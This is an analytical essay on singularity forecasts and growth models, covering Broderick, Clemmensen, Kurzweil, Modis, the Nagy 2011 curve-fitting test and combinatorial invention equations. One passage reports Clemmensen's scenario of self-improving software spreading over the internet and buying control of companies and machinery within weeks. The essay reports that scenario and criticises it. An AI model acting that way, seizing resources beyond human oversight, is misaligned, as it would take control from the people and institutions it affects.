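Broderick admitted that the curves were weak evidence. He asked whether they were artefacts of how people select and plot data, and observed that an exponential is just the next thing to try after a straight line. He also scored ideas for "bogosity" on a scale where evolution gets 0 and the flat Earth gets 10. He gave the supposed curve of scientific progress toward a Singularity a 5, the same score as parapsychology and the near-term prospects of nanotechnology.

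Broderick was less careful with one of his own examples, the largest known prime number. The record stood at 79 digits in 1951, 378,632 digits in September 1996 and more than two million in June 1999. He took this as a sign that the trend was speeding up, and the number of digits did double faster, about every 3.7 years before 1996 and about every 14 months afterwards. But the later records came from a project that let anyone with a computer join the search over the internet. Much of the acceleration could have come from using more machines, which is an increase in research effort and not a sign of stronger feedback. Broderick also noted that the whole series forms a remarkably straight line on a logarithmic plot, which indicates ordinary exponential growth.

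*Tearing Toward the Spike* describes seven paths that might lead to a Spike:

- Artificial intelligence reaches the human level and then passes it.
- Computers augment the abilities of living people.
- Neuroscientists learn to copy human minds into computers (uploading).
- People and machines on a network combine their intelligence.
- Nanoassembly lets machines build products from molecules upward.
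- Genomics, the study of whole sets of genes, leads to longer lives and enhanced human beings.
- Programmers deliberately build an AI that improves itself, instead of waiting for one to emerge from general progress.

Broderick wrote that these paths would interact, "generally hastening but sometimes slowing each other". This is the central claim of mutual acceleration, but he gives no model for it. He then discusses the paths one at a time, much as Stine had criticised science fiction writers for doing. Seven paths have 42 possible one-way links between them. A forecast based on their interaction would need at least a rough estimate of the direction and strength of the most important links.

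Even the links that Broderick discusses could either speed up progress or slow it down. If human-level AI needs nanotechnology, as he thought it might, better nanotechnology would bring AI closer, but AI would also have to wait for it. The effect would depend on which field was further ahead. Technologies can also hold each other back by competing for money and researchers. And success in one can reduce the pressure to improve another, as cheap coal did for the steam engine. Vinge mentioned a modern case, in which engineers use big gains in computer chips to make up for slow progress in batteries.

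The paths on the list can also be read as alternatives that do not need to interact. John Clark, who took part in the debate with Finney and colleagues, argued that only one path has to succeed. If each of the seven had an independent 20 percent chance of success, there would be a 79 percent chance that at least one would succeed. The chances are not independent, however, because most of the paths rely on better computers. Having several paths may make superhuman intelligence more likely, but it does not support the idea that several technologies speed each other up and produce a spike. Broderick's list is persuasive partly because it mixes the two readings.

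### Clemmensen's thresholds

The closest thing to a model in Broderick's book comes from Dan Clemmensen, the systems expert who expected "hyper-exponential" progress. *Paths to the Singularity* (Clemmensen, 1996) begins with familiar causes of acceleration. More people can contribute, each has more time to spare because necessities take less work, and progress yields tools that help to make further progress. Occasionally a tool, such as the printing press or the computer, is so useful that it marks a threshold and raises the growth rate itself. Growth is exponential between thresholds. The Singularity arrives when a threshold lets people generate further thresholds in rapid succession.

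Clemmensen added at once that he intended this as an analogy, "not as a rigorous or even a non-rigorous mathematical model!" The missing piece is how far apart the thresholds are. Suppose it takes 20 years to reach the first one, and that crossing each threshold raises the growth rate by half. There are then at least three possibilities:

- If each threshold takes the same number of doublings to reach as the one before, the waits are 20 years, 13.3, 8.9 and so on. All of them fit within 60 years, and growth becomes infinite.
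- If each takes half as many doublings again, every wait lasts 20 years. Growth rates rise by half every 20 years, with no singularity.
- If each takes twice as many doublings, the waits lengthen to 26.7 years, then 35.6, and growth rates climb more and more slowly.

The printing press and the computer are compatible with all three. They came roughly five centuries apart, and one interval isn't enough to tell whether the intervals are shrinking.

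Clemmensen also thought that any one of several technologies could set off the Singularity on its own. He expected the trigger to be a person working with a computer program on software that could improve itself across the internet. The result would use up the available gains within hours, then buy control of companies and order new machinery within three weeks at most. It could then develop nanotechnology and everything else. To onlookers, he wrote, all these technologies might seem to mature at the same time. This would look like mutual acceleration even though one technology had caused all the rest, and only the order of events would show the difference.

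Others doubted the speed and the choice of trigger. Broderick reported Hanson's reply that computers had been joining the internet for years without a conspicuous takeoff, and that the scenario was wishful thinking. Vinge agreed with Bostrom that nanotechnology without superintelligence would not lead to a singularity, because the design problems would become too complex and progress would level off.

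In 1998 Clemmensen contrasted his own "spike" with the "swell" that Anders Sandberg expected. One person or a handful of people might start a spike almost instantly, while a swell would involve much of the research community over perhaps a decade. Broderick's seven interacting paths resemble the swell more closely. New tools take time to build and to spread between fields, so a loop that runs through biology, chip factories and molecular machinery is unlikely to finish within hours.

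### How a Spike might fail to arrive

Broderick's *Tearing Toward the Spike* includes "No Spike" alternatives. In one, a catastrophe such as a nuclear war or an asteroid impact ends progress before the Spike. In another, technology keeps improving but never reaches a Spike, and the future remains recognisable.

Official forecasts of the time mostly assumed the second kind of future. In 1996 the US Air Force published a 3,300-page study of the world in 2025, with more than two hundred contributors. Broderick pointed out that none of its six scenarios included a truly discontinuous technology, although the planners had consulted experts on nanotechnology. The same year, British Telecommunications expected self-programming computers as early as 2005 and AI that emulated the human brain possibly by 2016. Broderick called these projections modest, and by his standards they were, since the company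 expected each advance to arrive separately and without setting off runaway progress.

He answered the objection that every trend saturates by pointing to a succession of S-curves, in which a new technique takes over as the old one levels off. This answer is good but incomplete, because the same argument could have been made about vehicle speeds in 1961, when no faster successor to the rocket was coming. Anyone who relies on it needs independent evidence that the next technique exists, or that people are getting better at finding new ones.

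Social resistance is a different kind of obstacle. The Australian philosopher and critic Russell Blackford raised it with Broderick, who discussed it in the essay but kept his forecast. People may fear a technology, forbid it or decline to pay for it, so what engineers can build does not determine how fast society changes, and charts of technical performance do not show this limit.

Vinge had argued that resistance would fail because every advance in automation brings economic and military advantages. A country that banned such advances would only ensure that somebody else got them first. He later added that new systems would be so much better and so easy to install that even owners of expensive older equipment would have to switch. In the 1998 debate, Finney was less sure. He imagined laboratories producing ideas much faster than society could absorb them, with some people racing ahead and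 others hanging back. Hanson answered that there had always been more ideas than people could put into practice, and that the rate of absorption had long limited growth.

Competition is a strong argument against a permanent worldwide ban, but a weaker one against delay. A spike requires each improvement to feed quickly into the next, so a ten-year wait for approval or investment at every step could keep growth rates from rising even if every technology was eventually accepted. The effect of resistance also depends on where it occurs. Biologists can still use the same methods in the laboratory if the public refuses to eat engineered crops, but the loop itself slows if towns refuse to host chip factories. A loop can also break without organised opposition, as falling birth rates showed.

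### The dates

Broderick expected the rise to become visible within 10 to 20 years of 2000, and everything to be in question by 2030, or by 2050 at the latest. His prediction was later and less precise than most of the forecasts he drew on.

| Forecaster | Event | Forecast date |
|---|---|---|
| Stine, 1961 | Near-infinite vehicle speed | By 1982 |
| Good, 1965 | Ultraintelligent machine | More likely than not by 2000 |
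| Vinge, 1993 | Greater-than-human intelligence | 2005–2030 |
| Clemmensen, 1996 | Self-improving superintelligence on the internet | Before May 2006 |
| Broderick, 2001 | Visible start of the Spike | 2010–2020 |
| Broderick, 2001 | Everything in question | 2030, or 2050 at the latest |

The dates that Stine, Good and Clemmensen gave have passed without the events they predicted. Vinge's forecast runs until 2030 and Broderick's until 2050. These forecasts are not independent tests of the idea, since Vinge built on Good, and Broderick built on Vinge and Clemmensen. They also concern different events, so a superhuman machine in 2029 would fulfil Vinge's forecast without showing that Broderick's seven paths had sped each other up.

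Clemmensen came to think it illogical to predict the date even ten years ahead. He reasoned that because technology advances exponentially or faster, most of the change needed for a singularity will happen in the last year before it. Broderick found this persuasive, although he called Clemmensen's own date preposterous. But the argument holds only for very fast growth. If a technology doubles every year, half of its progress up to any date falls in the final year. If it doubles every 18 months, the share is 37 percent, and with growth of 10 percent a year it is only 9 percent. The argument therefore depends on the extreme acceleration it is meant to help explain. It is also hard to reconcile with Broderick's forecast, because a rise that becomes visible by 2020 and transforms everything between 2030 and 2050 would give at least ten years' warning.

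## Kurzweil's equations and the test of the curves, 1999 to 2014

In *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, the American inventor Ray Kurzweil (2001) added equations to the idea of a technological spike, which Broderick's version lacked. In these equations, computing power and knowledge raise each other, but this alone produces only exponential growth. Kurzweil got faster growth by adding a separate assumption about spending. A statistical test in 2011 found that information technology had improved faster than exponentially over the long run, but it could not determine the exact shape of the curve.

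Related models already existed. Sandberg describes one from 1979, in which Rein Taagepera linked population, technology and natural resources. Moravec (1999) connected computing speed with world knowledge in *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, two years before Kurzweil's essay.

### The basic loop

Kurzweil argued that each stage of technology supplies better tools for building the next. He applied this "law of accelerating returns" to all technology and even to biological evolution. Like Broderick, he expected the Singularity to come from many technologies acting together, but his equations cover only computing.

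The clearest version is in *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* (2005), the appendix to Kurzweil's book *The Singularity Is Near*. Let V be the computing speed that a fixed sum of money buys, and W the world's knowledge of how to design and build computers. Then

V = c₁W

dW/dt = c₂V

where c₁ and c₂ are constants. More knowledge gives better computers, and better computers add to knowledge faster. Putting the first equation into the second gives dW/dt = c₁c₂W, so knowledge and computing power both grow exponentially. The feedback strength is 1, exactly at the threshold. Nobody measured this value. It follows from Kurzweil's decision to make both links proportional.

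Kurzweil's data seemed to show something faster. He plotted the speed per $1,000 of 49 calculators and computers from across the twentieth century. Speed doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and every year by about 2000. To explain the shrinking doubling times, he added spending on computing, N, and assumed that it grows exponentially:

N = c₃e^(c₄t)

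dW/dt = c₂NV

The percentage growth rate of knowledge is now proportional to spending, so it rises exponentially too. The solution is a double exponential:

W = W₀ exp[(c₁c₂c₃/c₄) e^(c₄t)]

Suppose knowledge at first grows by 10 percent a year and spending doubles every ten years. The growth rate is then 20 percent after ten years, 40 percent after twenty and 80 percent after thirty. By year thirty, knowledge has grown about 24,000-fold, compared with 20-fold if spending had stayed constant. (The 2001 essay has a slip here. Its final formula has the square of time in the exponent, which makes the growth rate rise by equal steps each year. The appendix has the correct form.)

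The extra acceleration comes from outside the loop between computing and knowledge, because in the equations spending (N) rises over time whatever happens to V and W. The loop itself still has a feedback strength of 1, so if spending stopped rising, growth would become exponential again.

In his verbal account, however, Kurzweil wrote that people put more resources into computing as it becomes more cost-effective, so spending responds to the technology. If spending were proportional to knowledge, dW/dt would be proportional to W², and knowledge would become infinite in a finite time. Even if spending rose only with the tenth root of knowledge, the feedback strength of the whole system would be 1.1, which also leads to a singularity eventually. The double exponential therefore depends on the assumption that spending does not respond to the technology, which contradicts Kurzweil's own description.

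### Which assumptions lead to infinity

Moravec began with a stronger link between knowledge and computing power. He pointed out that independent inventions multiply each other's effects. A better algorithm might halve the work, a better chip layout might double the calculations from the same components, and a better circuit might double the number of components. Together, the three would give an eightfold improvement. He therefore let each addition to knowledge multiply computing power, so that V = e^W.

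If people add to knowledge at a steady rate, computing power grows exponentially, as in Moore's law. If computers produce all the new knowledge, at a rate proportional to their speed, the result is a singularity. Moravec thought the most realistic model had both people and computers contributing. Computing power then grows almost exponentially while people produce most of the new knowledge, and rises to infinity as computers overtake them.

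Moravec then called his first assumption too optimistic, because new knowledge often makes old knowledge obsolete. He tried weaker assumptions and found the singularity hard to remove.

| Who or what produces knowledge | How computing power depends on knowledge | Result |
|---|---|---|
| People, at a steady rate | Each addition multiplies it | Exponential growth |
| Computers | Proportional to knowledge | Exponential growth |
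| Computers, with spending that grows exponentially by itself | Proportional to knowledge | Double exponential growth |
| Computers | Proportional to the square of knowledge, because the number of computers grows too | Singularity |
| Computers | Each addition multiplies it | Singularity |

Kurzweil agreed that inventions tend to multiply each other's effects, and called his own proportional rule conservative. He also showed in his appendix that if dW/dt = W^a and a is above 1, W becomes infinite in a finite time. He rejected such equations because he found infinite knowledge hard to imagine when matter and energy are apparently finite, and because he thought the trends so far matched a double exponential.

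He also proposed a network effect that gives a double exponential, with dW/dt = W + W log W. The W log W term comes from an estimate of a network's value. Bob Metcalfe, the inventor of Ethernet, had suggested that this value rises with the square of the number of users. Kurzweil thought this too high, because the internet doesn't become twice as useful to each person when it doubles in size. He instead let the value to each user rise with the logarithm of the number of users.

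The argument from finite resources does not favour a double exponential, because that curve also passes any finite limit, though later. Kurzweil's case for it therefore rests on the data. His wider forecast did not require infinite growth. In *Response to 'The Singularity Is Always Near'* (2006), he compared the Singularity to the event horizon of a black hole, which is hard to see past although nothing there is infinite.

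Kurzweil fitted a specific formula to the twentieth-century data:

log₁₀ S = 6 × 3.4^((year − 1900)/100) − 11

where S is the number of calculations per second that $1,000 buys. The table shows what it implies.

| Year | Calculations per second for $1,000 | Doubling time (years) |
|---|---|---|
| 1900 | 0.00001 | 4.1 |
| 1950 | 1.2 | 2.2 |
| 2000 | 2.5 billion | 1.2 |
| 2025 | 50,000 trillion | 0.9 |
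| 2050 | 4 × 10²⁶ | 0.65 |

In the appendix, Kurzweil estimated the capacity of a human brain at 10¹⁶ calculations per second. On his curve, $1,000 would buy that much computing around 2023 and the capacity of ten billion brains around 2049.

### Modis's objections

Theodore Modis, a physicist who works on forecasting, collected the data behind a central chart in Kurzweil's book. The chart shows major turning points in the history of the universe and of humanity coming at shorter and shorter intervals. In *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen*, Modis (2012) argued that these data could not support a Singularity.

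#### Milestones and hindsight

Modis had gathered 302 milestones from 15 timelines and grouped them into 28 clusters, from the Big Bang to the internet. He acknowledged that only 12 of the timelines were independent, that one had come without dates, which he supplied himself, and that another consisted of his own guesses.

He turned dates into a measure of change by defining a milestone's importance as the change it brings multiplied by the time until the next milestone, and then assuming that all milestones are equally important. Halving the gap between milestones therefore doubles the change by definition, so the whole acceleration depends on which events people put on the list.

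Modis himself suggested that the crowding might be an illusion, because people remember recent events better than old ones. On average, each of his milestones is about twice as long ago as the next. Someone in 1500 with the same habits of memory could have drawn up a similar list, with events crowding toward their own time. This is a serious objection to the milestone chart, but it doesn't affect measured quantities such as the speed of computers.

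The list also can't determine the shape of the curve. Modis fitted it with an exponential and with the bell-shaped rate of change of an S-curve, and got very different forecasts. The exponential put the next five milestones in 2009, 2015, 2018, 2020 and 2021, with infinite change soon afterwards. The S-curve put the next two in 2033 and 2078. *The 21st Century Singularity and its Big History Implications* treats the combined series of Kurzweil and Modis as a hyperbola with a mathematical singularity.

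In *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change*, an update with twenty more years of data, Modis reported that none of the milestones an exponential would have produced by then had appeared. This counts against the exponential, but his S-curve hasn't been especially accurate either. Modis (2025), in *Complexity in the Wake of Artificial Intelligence*, counts AI as a milestone comparable to the internet and expects the next one around 2050 to 2052. AI therefore arrived at least eight years before the date his S-curve gave. Modis (2026), in *The Rise and Possible Decline of Societal Complexity*, still expects the rise in novelty to begin slowing soon. Such forecasts are hard to test because someone has to decide what counts as a milestone.

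#### S-curves within S-curves

Modis also objected more generally that natural growth which looks exponential always turns out to be the early part of an S-curve. He calculated that the difference is visible by the time an S-curve reaches 13 percent of its ceiling, when the matching exponential is 15 percent too high. He judged that American oil production, transistors per chip and world population had each begun to affect society seriously at between 7 and 13 percent of its ceiling. From this he concluded that technologies which already seemed explosive had at most about a 14-fold increase left.

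In a reply printed with the chapter, Kurzweil said he had made the same point about S-curves himself. Like Broderick, he expected new techniques to take over as old ones level off. He counted chips with ever smaller transistors as already the fifth technique in computing, after electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes and separate transistors. Modis had anticipated this reply, arguing that a series of small S-curves forms a larger one, which also levels off.

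Kurzweil and Modis may both be right about the general pattern, but they disagree about how high the limit is. If growth still fits an exponential closely, the limit is probably at least several times higher than the present level, but it could be a thousand or a billion times higher. Modis's 14-fold limit comes from three examples and his own judgement of when each began to matter. Kurzweil used the physics of computation to argue that a further improvement of trillions of times is possible. That shows there is room to improve, but it doesn't show that engineers will find the techniques to do it.

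A forecaster can easily set a ceiling too low, as Modis did for internet use. He wrote that use in the United States had reached its ceiling at 72 percent of the population, and that outside the United States and the European Union it would level off at 33 percent within ten years, though he expected another wave of growth after that. By 2024 about two-thirds of the world's people were online, far more than those ceilings allow.

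Modis also gave a reason to interpret shrinking product cycles carefully. In his model of successive S-curves, the steps are short at the beginning of the series, long in the middle and short again near the end. If new products replace old ones faster and faster, the field could be starting to grow rapidly or nearing its limit.

#### One industry or all technology

Modis pointed out that American economic output in constant dollars had already fallen below an exponential path, and that an S-curve fitted it better. Kurzweil answered that his law covers the price-performance and capacity of information technologies, so economic output, car accidents and population have nothing to do with his thesis.

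That is much narrower than the 2001 essay, which applied the law to all of technology. It is also hard to reconcile with the 2005 appendix, which says that exponential growth in the power of technology causes exponential economic growth. If the law covers only information technology, slow economic growth is not evidence against it, but rapid progress in computing is also not evidence of a spike in other technologies. Broderick's Spike requires computing to speed up other fields, such as biology and manufacturing.

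Kurzweil had a stronger case when he rejected the charge that he equated intelligence with hardware speed. He cited the mathematician Martin Grötschel's example of a production-planning problem that would have taken 82 years to solve in 1988 but took about a minute in 2003. Faster processors accounted for a factor of roughly 1,000 and better algorithms for roughly 43,000. One planning problem can't represent all software, but it shows that a chart of hardware can miss most of the progress.

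### The 2011 test

Kurzweil had based his double exponential on one measure of computing. Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2011), in *Superexponential Long-term Trends in Information Technology*, tested six, using data that Heebyung Koh and Christopher Magee had collected for a 2006 paper:

- Storage, from punched cards to optical disks, by volume and by cost.
- Bandwidth, from single cables to optical fibre, in total and by cost.
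- Computation, from mechanical calculators to supercomputers, in total and by cost.

Five of the six series begin in the nineteenth century. Each includes only technologies that outperformed everything before them, so Nagy and colleagues could follow the best available performance without data on every device.

Koh and Magee had fitted straight lines to the logarithms of the data, which assumes exponential growth. Nagy and colleagues used a more flexible curve:

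y = [1 + λ(α + βt)]^(1/λ)

Here y is performance, t is time, α and β set the level and the pace, and λ (lambda) sets the shape. If λ is zero, the formula becomes an ordinary exponential. If λ is positive, growth is slower than exponential. If λ is negative, growth is superexponential and the curve reaches infinity at a finite date.

The same curve solves the equation dy/dt = βy^(1−λ). This is the standard feedback equation with 1 − λ as the feedback strength, so a negative λ means a strength above 1. When λ is negative, the doubling time falls each year by 0.69 times the size of λ. Suppose the doubling time fell steadily from three years in 1930 to one year in 2000, roughly as Kurzweil described. Then λ would be only about −0.04, but the doubling time would reach zero in 2035.

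Errors close together in time tend to resemble each other, and Nagy and colleagues also allowed for this. When points run above the trend for several years, treating each one as independent evidence could make a bend in the curve look more certain than it is.

λ was negative and statistically significant in all six series. Doubling times had shrunk for storage, bandwidth and computation, and a plain exponential did not fit. *Moore's Law over 125 Years* (2023) nevertheless describes computing as a nearly pure exponential that continued through wars, recessions and changes of technique.

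#### Three curves that fit

Rejecting a single exponential still leaves several possible curves, so Nagy and colleagues compared their hyperbola with Kurzweil's double exponential and with two exponentials joined at a break. The economist William Nordhaus had found such a break in the growth of computing speed around the Second World War. Researchers who pick the date of a break themselves can support almost any conclusion, so Nagy and colleagues estimated the date from the data.

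The comparison scored each curve on how closely it fitted the data, with a penalty for extra parameters. The two joined exponentials scored better than the hyperbola in five of the six series, and the double exponential scored worse than the hyperbola in four. But the differences were much too small to show which curve was best.

The growth rate keeps rising under the hyperbola and the double exponential, but under two joined exponentials it rose once and has been constant since, which is not a spike. All three curves stay close together over the period with data and separate widely only in the forecasts. The estimated dates of the singularities were also too uncertain to be useful.

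The result is therefore good evidence for past acceleration, but Kurzweil's claim that the data match a double exponential was too strong. Nagy and colleagues warned that curves fitted to past data may not predict future performance. They said the trends might end because of physical limits or the cost of chip factories, which was doubling every three years.

### Why the curves do not reveal the cause

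Strong enough mutual acceleration would shorten doubling times, but other causes can too. One is rising research effort, including the growing effort behind Moore's law. For example, fitting the 2011 curve to the output of Kurzweil's equations would give a negative λ, although the feedback strength in those equations is exactly 1.

A single change of technique could also be responsible. If electronic machines allow faster improvement than mechanical ones, a long series covering both will bend upward once, even if no technology helps another.

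A further problem is that costs can also depend on production. Under Wright's law, the cost of a product falls by a fixed percentage each time its cumulative production doubles, for instance because manufacturers learn from experience. If cumulative production doubles every two years and each doubling cuts the cost by 20 percent, the cost falls by 20 percent every two years, which looks the same on a chart as steady progress with time. If cumulative production then starts doubling every year, the cost falls twice as fast, although manufacturers learn no more from each doubling. MIT News' *How to predict the progress of technology* reports on a later study by some of the same researchers, in which Wright's law and Moore's law fitted past data equally well.

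Nagy and colleagues derived their own curve without any feedback. They assumed that each innovation needs many separate things to be ready and arrives when the last one is, and that the cost of a technology at any given date depends on how likely the innovation is to have arrived by then. If the innovation has a latest possible arrival date, performance rises superexponentially as that date approaches. The requirements can be independent of one another, so none has to speed up the others. Nagy and colleagues offered this only as a possible explanation, but it shows that the shape of a curve can't establish that technologies speed each other up.

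Better evidence would come from studying the process itself, for example by testing whether better computers let the same number of engineers, with the same budget, design the next chips sooner.

### Chip speed and prices since then

In 1965 Gordon Moore, later a co-founder of Intel, predicted that the number of transistors on a chip would double every year, and in 1975 he changed this to every two years. Our World in Data's *What is Moore's Law?* (2023) still gives a doubling time of about two years. Transistor counts have therefore grown roughly exponentially, without the shrinking doubling times that Kurzweil reported for price-performance.

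Other measures slowed. Luke Muehlhauser and Lila Rieber, in *Exponential and non-exponential trends in information technology*, reviewed the record in 2014:

- Clock speed, the number of steps a processor takes per second, stopped growing exponentially in 2004. Chip makers then used their extra transistors to put several processors on each chip. A chart in Kurzweil's 2005 book had relied on an industry forecast that clock speed would keep rising, and actual speeds fell far short.
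- Computations per dollar were still growing exponentially after adjustment for inflation.
- The main type of computer memory (DRAM) had quadrupled in capacity every three years for two decades. From 1998 its capacity doubled only every two years, and it doubled just once between 2006 and 2010.
- Hard-disk prices had fallen exponentially for about thirty years. They rose after floods in Thailand destroyed factories in October 2011, and then stayed comparatively flat.

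In his 2012 reply to Modis, Kurzweil said that the price-performance of computing was still speeding up, and gave a chart that ran to 2008. As a rough check on what happened next, the table compares Kurzweil's formula with the launch prices and peak speeds of three of Nvidia's top consumer graphics cards, which do many calculations at once.

| Graphics card | Launch price | Trillion calculations per second for $1,000 | Kurzweil's curve for that year (trillion) |
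|---|---|---|---|
| GTX 580 (2010) | $499 | 3.2 | 1.1 |
| RTX 4090 (2022) | $1,599 | 52 | 5,000 |
| RTX 5090 (2025) | $1,999 | 52 | 50,000 |

The 2010 card was ahead of the curve, even though a card is only part of a computer. By 2025, the newest card was below the curve by a factor of about a thousand. Price-performance had risen 16-fold in a little over 14 years, doubling every 3.5 years, or about every three years after adjusting for inflation. At launch prices, it did not improve between 2022 and 2025.

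This comparison uses standard 32-bit arithmetic, but Kurzweil assumed that future computers would mostly do the simpler calculations of neural networks, which he expected to be at least 100 times cheaper. Nvidia's highest figure for the 2025 card, at very low precision, is about 3,350 trillion operations per second. Using that figure narrows the gap with the curve to a factor of about 30 and shortens the doubling time since 2010 to about 1.6 years, though part of the gain comes from less exact arithmetic. Even so, the doubling time is longer than the one year Kurzweil reported around 2000, and his formula predicted it would fall below one year by now.

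## Models in which inventions combine, 1998 to 2023

Many inventions are combinations of older ones. The aeroplane, for example, combined the glider with the internal combustion engine. Each invention can also become part of later ones, so the number of possible inventions grows much faster than the number of actual ones. From 1998, economists and biologists built models on this idea, which explain acceleration by the process of combining inventions rather than only by the shape of a curve. In most of these models, technology grows explosively unless something limits how many combinations people can try.

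### Weitzman's limit on research

Weitzman (1998), in *Recombinant Growth*, compared research to an agricultural station that crosses existing plant varieties to get better ones. A stock of A ideas contains A(A − 1)/2 possible pairs. If the number of ideas grew by 5 percent a year, the number of pairs would grow by about 10 percent. If a fixed share of new pairs worked, the yearly number of new ideas would also grow by about 10 percent, and the stock could not keep growing at only 5 percent. The same problem arises at any steady growth rate, so growth must either speed up or die away.

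*Taking a stab at some psychohistory*, an essay on models of innovation, gives an example with 100 ideas where 1 percent of pairs work. The table continues the example, rounding successes down and counting each pair only once.

| Period | Ideas at the start | New pairs to try | Growth in ideas during the period |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 4,950 | 49% |
| 1 | 149 | 6,076 | 40% |
| 2 | 209 | 10,710 | 51% |
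| 3 | 316 | 28,034 | 89% |
| 4 | 596 | 127,540 | 214% |
| 5 | 1,871 | 1.6 million | 840% |
| 6 | 17,591 | 153 million | 8,700% |

By the end, each stock is roughly the square of the one before, divided by 200, which is double exponential growth. But starting from 40 ideas, the same rule gives 47, then 50, then 51, and then growth stops because the 50 new pairs yield less than one success.

Weitzman's brake is the cost of turning a possible idea into a usable one. Tsur and Zemel (2006), in *Endogenous Recombinant Growth*, set out the equation:

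new ideas = H × π(sY/H)

H is the number of new combinations, Y is the economy's output and s is the share of output spent on research. Each combination therefore receives sY/H, and π is its chance of success at that level of spending. The chance is zero with no spending, rises with spending at a diminishing rate, and can't exceed 1.

While combinations are few, there is enough money to develop all of them properly, and their number limits progress. Once they are very numerous, each receives so little that its chance of success is roughly proportional to the money spent on it. If the number of combinations then rises tenfold and the budget stays the same, each has a tenth of the money and a tenth of the chance, so the number of successes doesn't change. In the equation, π(sY/H) becomes b × sY/H, where b is a constant. H cancels out, leaving

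new ideas = b × sY

With a constant research budget, a larger stock of ideas then doesn't change the number of new ideas, so the feedback strength is zero. Growth continues because ideas raise output, and a constant share of a larger output pays for more research. If capital grows in step with knowledge, output does too, and the loop produces exponential growth. As in Kurzweil's basic equations, growth is exponential because the links are assumed to be proportional.

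In the essay's example, testing a pair costs $1 million. American output in 2020 was $21 trillion, enough to test 21 million pairs if the country spent it on nothing else. Testing the pairs in period 5 would take about 7.5 percent of that output, but testing those in period 6 would cost more than seven times the entire output.

The result requires the cost of a successful idea to settle at a constant level. Growth can slow or stop if ideas become harder to combine, and it can reach a singularity if they become easier to combine. Tsur and Zemel also show that when society chooses how much to spend on research, an economy with too little capital eventually stagnates, even if a richer one with the same technology would keep growing.

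#### Better ideas, not just more of them

Weitzman's model counts useful ideas, but a light bulb is valuable mainly because it gives better light than a candle, not because it adds a second source of light. *Recipes and Economic Growth*, by the economist Charles Jones, treats research as a search for combinations that beat the best one so far.

Suppose the quality of combinations follows a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Beating a quality of 0 takes two tries on average, beating 1 takes about six, and beating 5 takes more than three million. The best quality found in K tries rises roughly with the square root of the logarithm of K. If N ingredients allow 2^N combinations, the best quality therefore rises roughly with the square root of N. If the number of ingredients grew by 2 percent a year, the best quality would rise by only about 1 percent a year, even though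 the number of combinations would grow much faster.

In this model, the difficulty of finding improvements cancels the combinatorial explosion. This requires that people can sort through the possibilities for free and spend money only on the promising ones. If every attempt cost money, even exponentially growing research budgets could not keep up with the number of combinations, and progress would slow. Just 266 ideas have about as many combinations as the observable universe has atoms. Some later models treat AI as extra capacity for searching through them.

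Weitzman and Jones therefore both derive exponential growth, but from conflicting assumptions about the cost of search. Income per person in the leading economies has grown at a fairly steady rate for a century. Both models fit that record, so it can't show which is right.

### The equation of the adjacent possible

The biologist Stuart Kauffman uses the term "adjacent possible" for everything that is one step away from what already exists. When the rocket pioneer Robert Goddard was at work in the early twentieth century, the space shuttle had come within reach in this sense, but before rocketry it had not. The theory of the adjacent possible (TAP) turns this idea into an equation. Cortês, Kauffman and colleagues (2023), in *The TAP equation*, write it as

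Mₜ₊₁ = (1 − μ)Mₜ + Σ αᵢ C(Mₜ, i)

- Mₜ is the number of different kinds of object at step t.
- μ is the share of objects that disappear at each step, through obsolescence or extinction.
- i is the number of objects in a combination. The sum (Σ) runs from pairs (i = 2) up to all Mₜ objects at once.
- C(Mₜ, i) is the number of ways to choose i objects from Mₜ.
- αᵢ is the success rate, meaning the share of combinations of size i that produce a new object at each step. It usually falls as i rises, because larger combinations are harder to make work.

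Suppose there are two objects at the start, every combination produces a new object, and nothing disappears. The two objects form one pair, which makes three objects. Three objects form three pairs and one triple, which makes seven. Seven objects form 120 combinations, which makes 127. The next step gives 2^127 − 1, or about 10^38. The total rises far faster than repeated squaring, because each total becomes the exponent of 2 in the next.

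Part of this growth is double counting, because the equation counts the first pair again at every step. The series without repeats is 2, 3, 6, 59, 6 × 10^17, so the repeats do not cause the explosive growth.

#### Low success rates and obsolescence

Most combinations don't work, so a realistic success rate is far below 1. The table shows results from Cortês and colleagues, who used the same success rate for combinations of every size and defined an explosion as more than ten billion objects.

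| Starting objects | Success rate | Share lost per step | Steps to explosion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 5 |
| 2 | 0.01 | 0 | 85 |
| 2 | 0.0001 | 0 | 7,800 |
| 10 | 0.0001 | 0 | 20 |
| 2 | 0.01 | 0.001 | 94 |
| 2 | 0.01 | 0.004 | 167 |
| 2 | 0.01 | 0.004999 | 686 |
| 2 | 0.01 | 0.01 | Never |

A lower success rate delays the explosion but doesn't prevent it. Each new object at least doubles the number of possible combinations, so the wait for the next object is at most half as long. The waits add up to a finite time, as in Solomonoff's example of computers that make computers faster. A continuous version of the equation therefore has a singularity.

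Obsolescence can prevent the explosion if it is fast enough at the start. With two objects and a success rate of 0.01, the single pair adds 0.01 objects per step. A loss rate of 0.005 removes the same number, so that is the critical rate. At any higher rate the objects die out, while any lower rate, even 0.004999, only delays the explosion. The critical rate rises steeply with the starting number of objects, and with ten objects and the same success rate, no rate of loss could stop the explosion.

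Chance matters when there are few objects. In *Dynamics of a birth-death process based on combinatorial innovation*, Steel, Hordijk and Kauffman (2019) studied a random version and proved that it always ends in explosion or extinction. They ran it ten times, starting with ten objects and giving each object a 1 percent chance of being lost per step. Seven runs exploded and three died out. Once a run reached about 100 objects, the explosion followed quickly.

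Extinction is a reasonable way to model technology in small, isolated societies, such as that of the Tasmanians, who lost the ability to make bone tools. It is less convincing for modern technology. Carriages disappeared because cars replaced them, and engineers can still use what carriage makers knew.

### An exponential with almost no warning

Many new objects are modifications of a single older one, such as a new model that fixes a fault in the last. Cortês and colleagues include modification in a "two-scale" version of the equation, where it is common and successful combination is very rare. In their example, modification adds 1 percent per step, and one in a million combinations succeeds.

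At first almost all growth comes from modification, so the curve is very close to an exponential. Combinations become the main source of growth at about 17 objects, around step 210. The table shows the equation's values up to that point.

| Objects | Growth per step | Share of new objects that come from combinations | Steps until more than ten billion objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.01% | 1% | About 60 |
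| 12 | 1.03% | 3% | About 40 |
| 14 | 1.12% | 10% | About 25 |
| 17 | 1.77% | 44% | About 11 |
| 20 | 6.2% | 84% | 5 |

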